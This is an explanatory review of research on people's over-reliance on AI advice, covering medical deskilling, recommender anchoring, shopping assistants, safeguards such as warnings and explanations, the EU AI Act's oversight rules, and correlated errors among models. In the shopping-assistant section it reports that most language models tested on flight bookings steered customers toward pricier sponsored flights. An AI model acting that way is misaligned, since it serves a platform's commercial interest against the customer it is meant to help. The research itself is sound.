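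Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to a program that flags growths may search less carefully without it, and might recover after a few weeks of working alone. A real loss of skill would take longer to reverse. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the program. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to several months with or without AI, then measuring everyone's unaided detection more than once.

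How much the drop matters depends on how often doctors still work without AI. In the trial of 685 colonoscopy patients described earlier, a program raised detection by 14.4 percentage points while it was running. If that gain and the 6.0-point drop both held in one hospital, detection would improve overall as long as doctors used the program in more than about 30 percent of examinations (6.0/(6.0 + 14.4)). The two figures come from different doctors and patients, so this is only a rough guide. A failure of the program would be a greater concern for a hospital that had come to depend on it.

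### Predicted ratings and willingness to pay

Online services often predict how much a customer will like something and display the prediction as a rating. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments in which these predictions influenced people's own ratings, including ratings of television programmes they had just watched. The anchoring index measures this effect by dividing the difference between two groups' average ratings by the difference between the predictions they saw. If a service randomly shows some viewers a prediction of 3.5 stars and others 2.5, and their ratings average 3.2 and 2.8, the index is (3.2 − 2.8)/(3.5 − 2.5), or 0.4.

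*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports that randomly assigned song recommendations also changed how much people would pay, even after the researchers accounted for participants' preferences. Participants had some reason to use these recommendations, because they appeared to be personal. Viewers of the television programmes had less reason to do so, since they already knew whether they had enjoyed the programmes. Their ratings may still have changed without any change in how much they enjoyed them.

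When viewers see a predicted rating before giving their own, the prediction can influence their answer and make the recommender look more accurate in its own records than it is. For example, a viewer who would have given 3.0 stars might see a prediction of 3.5 and answer 3.2. The prediction then appears to be wrong by 0.3 stars instead of 0.5. If the service trains on such ratings, it learns partly from the effect of its own predictions.

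Some records do include an outcome that the advice can be checked against. Gies College of Business' *Does artificial intelligence bias human decision making?* (2020) describes a study of a website that evaluated initial coin offerings, which raise money for ventures by selling new digital tokens. A bot rated each offering before human experts did. The experts generally agreed with the bot whether it was right or wrong, although they were better at rejecting weak offerings it had overrated than at recognising good ones it had underrated. But they might have made some of the same mistakes without seeing the bot's rating, as the doctors in Madrid did.

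### Shopping with an AI assistant

AI shopping assistants can change what people buy without changing what they like. A shopper may choose the first product an assistant names to save time, even if they like it no more than before. Sales records don't show the reason for the choice.

Columbia Business School describes randomised experiments with millions of shoppers on a large online marketplace between September 2023 and June 2024. AI-based improvements to search and customer support led more shoppers to complete a purchase. Random assignment shows that the AI caused the extra sales. But purchase counts don't reveal whether shoppers found products that suited them better or bought things they would otherwise have done without. ProMarket describes an experiment that also assessed product quality, in which people who used ChatGPT for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better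 products.

Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether an assistant created an interest or responded to one, because people who ask about running shoes are already thinking of buying some. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, used browsing records to try to separate the two. They looked at users who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it, and compared their behaviour after the recommendation with matched placebo periods. Google searches for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points, visits to its website by 2.4 and visits to its pages at retailers by 1.0.

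The comparison controls for users' habitual interest in a brand, but it may not control for a new interest that prompted them to consult the assistant that day. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Even if the assistant caused all the extra visits, they show that people noticed the brand, not that they came to prefer it. Researchers could test for a changed preference by offering buyers cash in exchange for the product, or by asking them to choose again later without the assistant.

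A recommendation can lead people to spend more even if their preferences stay the same, particularly when the seller pays for the recommendation. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 language models on flight bookings in which the platform's interests conflicted with the customer's. Fifteen of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often customers accept such recommendations.

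## Trials of safeguards against over-reliance

A safeguard against over-reliance should make people reject wrong advice without making them reject too much right advice. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting right advice always produces an error, its effect is

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × w − a × r

A safeguard against over-reliance can lead people to reject more of an AI's wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject more of its right advice. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the safeguard must cut acceptance of wrong advice by nine percentage points for every point it cuts from acceptance of right advice to prevent as many mistaken acceptances as it causes mistaken rejections. This ratio rises with the AI's accuracy, making it harder for added suspicion to improve decisions.

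Rewards and feedback helped participants in Shaw and Nave's study reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. But few workplaces can tell people after every decision whether the AI was right, so researchers have tested safeguards that don't require knowing the right answer.

### Warnings

A warning is the easiest safeguard to add. Vicente and Matute had earlier found that participants kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three further experiments in which they tested warnings. Participants again diagnosed an invented disease. They classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI, which was wrong about the ten samples of one kind, and then classified 25 samples alone.

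The first experiment had 175 students. One group read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online. In both, everyone who received the AI's recommendations read that such systems can help to reduce human error, and some also read that the systems are not infallible and can be biased. The table shows the percentage of problem samples that people misclassified. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

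| Experiment and message | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| First: no accuracy information | 29 | 19 |
| First: "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| First: "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| Second: no warning | 30 | 28 |
| Second: general warning | 17 | 14 |
| Third: no warning | 35 | 24 |
| Third: general warning | 32 | 15 |
| Third: general warning, no AI at any point | 4 | 6 |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error works better than stating the accuracy. The averages were consistent with this, but the difference between the groups given these two messages was not statistically significant. The only significant difference between groups was between those told "20% wrong" and those given no information, in the second half of the assisted phase. That result does not show that one message works better than the other.

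The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment, but in the third it barely changed the errors people made with the AI. After the AI was removed, warned people made errors 15 percent of the time and uninformed people 24 percent, a difference that was not significant either. The warning probably does some good, since warned groups made fewer errors than uninformed ones in all six comparisons, but it is unclear how much. In the third experiment, warned people with the AI still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who never had it.

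The warnings did no visible harm, since people rarely misclassified the samples on which the AI was right, whether or not they had read one. But this task was unlikely to reveal any harm, because people can classify most of these samples correctly without help, so ignoring the AI's correct advice would have made little difference. Ignoring it could do much more harm when a doctor needs the advice.

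Not knowing the AI's error rate doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The uninformed students made the most errors on the problem samples, yet when asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, they guessed 22 percent on average, close to the true 17 percent. Warnings also made no reliable difference to how people classified evenly mixed samples, which the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, people who were warned classified 59 percent of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 66 percent for people who weren't.

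### Ratings of individual answers

Users who know that an AI is wrong one time in five still can't tell which recommendations to reject, but a cue about each case might help them. One way to provide such a cue is to give several other language models the case and the AI's proposed answer, ask each how likely the answer is to be right, and show the user the average. If the ratings were 90, 85 and 35 percent, the average would be 70, and a physician could see from the spread that one model disagrees.

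The value of agreement depends on whether the raters make different mistakes. Suppose the advice is right 80 percent of the time, and each rater approves 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the raters err independently, the chance that an answer approved by all three is wrong is

0.2 × 0.2³ / (0.2 × 0.2³ + 0.8 × 0.9³) = 0.003

or 0.3 percent. If the raters always approve and reject the same answers, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is

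0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.053

or 5.3 percent. A physician would see the same three approvals in both situations, though the risk is almost 20 times as high in the second.

Real models probably fall between these extremes. They learn from similar text, and in Lior and colleagues' framing study eleven models varied less among themselves than five people did. If the wording of a case leads one model to favour surgery, it may lead the raters to favour it too. Their approval would then give the physician a reason to stop checking when checking matters most. Adding more raters wouldn't help with a mistake that all of them make. A demanding test would therefore use errors that models make on their own, because raters have no particular tendency to share an error a researcher invented.

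### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, on decisions about nutrition. One showed the AI's explanation only on request. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations immediately, but the combined result doesn't measure how well each one worked.

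Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested different ways of providing AI advice in separate experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition program that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half the pairs and could request it for the rest, which they did for only 27 percent of those pairs. They tended to follow the advice they requested, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy was about the same whether advice was automatic or optional.

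In another experiment, 77 people always saw the program's verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They seemed to ask when they already doubted the verdict, and were then less likely to follow it. This made them less accurate when the verdict was right. Any benefit when the verdict was wrong was too uncertain to confirm.

In the last experiment, 86 participants each matched some pairs without advice and some with the program's verdict shown from the start. For the rest, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy. The table gives the errors per 100 decisions, calculated from the reported rates.

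| Final error | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Saw a wrong verdict and agreed with it | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the program's mistake unprompted, so saw no verdict | – | 1.9 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

The difference between the totals was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, but the final answers in this experiment showed the opposite. People who judged first rejected fewer of the program's right verdicts (4.0 against 5.6 per 100 decisions) and shared more of its mistakes (2.8 against 2.1). They did keep their own wrong answer 41 percent of the time when the program rightly contradicted them. But that rate covers only people who already disagreed with the program, so it can't fairly be compared with the rate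 among people who saw every verdict.

There was also little over-reliance to remove. On the pairs of faces that the program got wrong, people made the same mistake 26 percent of the time before seeing its verdict and 28 percent of the time when the verdict was in view from the start. These figures come from only nine pairs, since the program was right about the other 111.

Judging before seeing the AI's suggestion may have a greater drawback in medicine. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. The kidney doctors who kept 93 wrong diagnoses after GPT-5 had offered the right one had also committed to a diagnosis first. A hospital that wants independent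 opinions may accept this drawback, particularly if its AI is not much better than its doctors.

### Explanations

Explanations should help people to tell right advice from wrong, because a bad recommendation may come with a visibly bad reason. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. The explanations showed which facts had influenced the AI, what would have changed its answer, or similar examples. Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is roughly

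g = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of scores

Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, and by 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) over the same kind of advice without explanations. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 equals about 1.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

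Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. In the studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias from flaws in design or reporting, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

A small average effect can also result from opposing effects that partly cancel out. In an online experiment with 200 people, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), gave half the participants explanations of an AI's price estimates. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with people less often abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the system more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were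 associated with more of these mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about how the explanations worked than about their overall effect. They found no comparable pattern in how often people followed correct advice.

Language models can explain their output in ordinary prose, which may be easier to check than a list of influential facts. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The table gives percentages, except for the gain, which is in percentage points. Ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations, and for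 the list they refer to its first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Radiologists' gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75 | 81–90 | 25–31 | 5.0 |
| List of five | 65 | 75–88 | 63–80 | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 91–94 | 30 | 12.2 |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists spotting the model's errors more easily when they could read its reasoning. The table supports this explanation only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often, so the reasoning may have reduced under-reliance instead.

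The accuracy of the advice also differed between formats. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94 percent with the reasoning, 96 percent with the list and 90 percent with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out cases where the format might have mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. Even so, part of the 12.2 points probably came from better advice, which would help a hospital just as much but isn't a safeguard against bad advice.

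### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch the errors of high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

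Under an amending regulation of July 2026, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

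Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act's provision on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, not a reduction in it. It also places the duty on the companies that provide the systems, although the organisations that use them control workload, training and working conditions, which contribute to the bias. A provider might try to comply by putting a notice in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should instead be read as requiring effective measures, and that technical standards should refer to current research. They also warn that overseers may overcorrect and reject sound advice, which could harm the people whose cases they decide.

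In these trials, awareness alone seemed to offer little protection against over-reliance. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that the AI made errors, but many still followed it. A 20-hour course on evaluating AI output did not protect Qazi's physicians from mistakes planted in GPT-4o's responses. Overseers do better when they have independent evidence, as child welfare staff in Allegheny County did when their software showed the wrong scores. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override a system, but that power is of limited use if they cannot independently tell when the system is wrong.

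Enforcement will also be difficult because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right decision, and in many cases nobody does. A regulator could still test overseers on past cases with known outcomes, including some where the system was wrong, and count the errors they catch and the good advice they reject.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Kokje's participants, who had the easier task of comparing two photographs, agreed with 28 percent of the program's wrong verdicts. If two such people erred independently, both would agree with a wrong verdict about 8 percent of the time (0.28²).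 The real figure would probably be higher, because people tend to misjudge the same faces.

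## Pooled studies of decision quality

The kidney doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions did better than those who worked alone, but worse than GPT-5 did by itself. Both comparisons come out differently in different trials, so researchers pool the trials in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

### People, AI and the two together

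*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which Haag also used to pool studies of explanations. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of participants' scores. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that average accuracy was 2.3 points lower. In the table, a positive number means that people with AI did better. "Deciding" means choosing among options or giving a number, and "creating" means open-ended work such as writing.

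| Results pooled | Number | Compared with the better of people or AI alone | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

People did better with AI than without it. The effect size was g = 0.64, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But on average, the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, did better alone than the two did together. The gain for creative work could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant.

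The biggest difference was between tasks where the AI did better than people and tasks where people did better than the AI. An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong illustrates this because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55 percent of the reviews right alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. They got 81 percent of the birds right alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was more than either scored alone. If people and the AI erred independently, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds, and people using the AI came close to that limit only on the birds.

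Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't test it directly.

The overall figure of −0.23 depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. The average of −0.54 and 0.46, weighted by the number of results, is −0.21, so a collection with more tasks that people do well could have shown a gain. Even among decisions scored by accuracy, the combination beat both people alone and AI alone in 140 of 315 results. The comparison is also slightly too demanding because it uses whichever of the two scored better, and part of that lead may be luck.

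Many participants also had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments lacked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them how their decisions had turned out. People and AI together performed somewhat better in experiments that gave such feedback, but the evidence is tentative.

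### What stronger models change

The search for these experiments ended in mid-2023, and most of the systems were classifiers or other programs that did not generate text. Current models are far stronger, so the AI will be better than the person on many more tasks. If the old pattern holds, people will gain more from AI advice than before, but they will also be more likely to make the AI's answers worse.

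A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, supports this so far. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The gain over people alone was again larger when the AI was better than the people.

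The second figure is much less secure than the first. It comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because fewer than one in ten results included a test of the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals publish small studies mainly if they find an effect. The analysis mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, so 0.53 does not measure decision quality alone. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

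Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis had found suggestive evidence of this, but from only four results. In both analyses the researchers compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so the improvement may have had another cause. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas in the 2024 analysis they made no significant difference.

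In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found a clear exception to the average loss. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o (2024) alone was right 71 percent of the time. Conversation with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, to above the model's own. Even Llama 3.1 8B (2024), which scored only 39 percent alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 points. People also improved on questions that the models could not solve alone.

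Riedl and Weidmann found very different results when they applied the same method to an older experiment. Its 1,621 participants saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement they could have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

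Conversation may let people correct a model's mistakes, but the two experiments also used different questions and AIs. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the chatbot's wrong answers misled participants even though they could question it as much as they liked. However, hidden instructions told the chatbot to stick to its wrong answers, and an ordinary model might have admitted its mistakes.

### How accurate advice must be to help

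In the first of those puzzle experiments, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and access to a wrong one lowered it by about 15. If the chatbot is right on a share a of questions, the average change in accuracy, in points, is

25a − 15(1 − a)

This is positive when a is greater than 15/(25 + 15), or 37.5 percent, so on these figures advice can be wrong more often than right and still help on average.

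The calculation assumes that the two effects don't change with the chatbot's accuracy, although people might stop consulting a chatbot that was usually wrong and might check a reliable one's answers less. It also assumes that the chatbot is no more likely to make mistakes on easy questions, where they do the most harm, than on hard ones.

Both figures are averages over every puzzle on which people could have consulted the chatbot, although Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents the 25 points as the gain when people consulted a correct one. People consulted it only about half the time. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, both effects would be nearly twice as large for them, but the break-even point would barely move.

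Passing the break-even point means only that people do better with the advice than without it. People alone solved about 46 percent of the puzzles, so their accuracy with the chatbot would be

46 + 25a − 15(1 − a) = 31 + 40a

The table compares this with the chatbot's own accuracy, in percent.

| Chatbot alone | People alone | People with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46 | 43 |
| 45 | 46 | 49 |
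| 60 | 46 | 55 |
| 95 | 46 | 69 |

People using the chatbot do better than both people alone and the chatbot alone only when its accuracy is between 37.5 and about 52 percent. Above that, they would do better to copy all its answers. The last row probably exaggerates the gap between people using the chatbot and the chatbot alone, since people would likely consult it more often if they knew it was right 95 percent of the time. But the table shows the main pattern in the pooled studies, in which a strong AI improves people's decisions but they still do worse than the AI alone.

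Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose 1,000 patients see doctors who respond to advice as these participants did, and the advice is right for 950 of them. It produces about 238 extra correct decisions (950 × 0.25) and 7.5 extra mistakes (50 × 0.15). Suppose also that those 950 are routine cases, where each extra correct decision saves a $100 test, and the other 50 are emergencies, where each extra mistake costs $10,000. The advice then saves $23,750 and costs $75,000. At this level of accuracy, it does more harm than good whenever an extra mistake costs more than about 32 times what an extra correct decision saves.

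Vaccaro and colleagues point out that even if an AI is more accurate than people on average, a person may be worth including if that person prevents a few disastrous mistakes. Most of the experiments they pooled reported a single measure of overall accuracy, which would not reveal this benefit.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Organisations often guard against error by asking more than one person. This works best when people make different mistakes. If three doctors each misjudge 10 percent of cases independently, the majority is wrong in only

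3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent of cases. If all three simply follow the same model, and it is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the majority is wrong in 10 percent too.

Real groups probably fall in between. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a simple way to calculate this, which applies equally well to people. In a share π of cases everyone errs together, and in the rest each decider errs independently with probability α. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the majority is wrong if each decider is wrong 10 percent of the time. In the middle column, half of those errors are shared (π = 0.05, α = 0.053).

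| Deciders | No shared errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |

When half the errors are shared, adding more deciders cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5 percent. A second opinion is also much less useful, because when the first doctor is wrong, the second is wrong too in about 53 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent if their errors were independent.

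Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using several may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a low standard, though, because test writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree more than 33 percent of the time.

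The agreement can be even stronger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but a user would not have known which model was right.

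The number of votes can be converted into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation among nine models was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

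Chen found similar failures among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026). All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent). On 79 science questions, the models shared almost no failures when they chose from a list of answers, but they all failed the same ten (12.7 percent) when they had to write their own. Decisions outside a test rarely come with a list of answers, so the figure for written answers is probably the better guide. The counts are small, and a mistake in an answer key would also look like an error that every model shares.

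Majority votes among three models did worse on average than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points. Mixing models helps a little, provided it doesn't bring in much weaker ones.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 check samples of the GPT agents' work, and it found no incorrect figures in the data from 30 papers. They acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a check by independent people.

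When employers use language models to screen applicants, the same person may be turned down everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged would have had little chance of finding a firm that disagreed.

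It is harder to establish whether errors are already spreading from models to groups of people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions, and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison may be misleading unless both sets of correlations come from the same questions, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

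Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open on a public forecasting site both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The site's combined forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After accounting for that, he found no detectable influence from the models. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts were more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.
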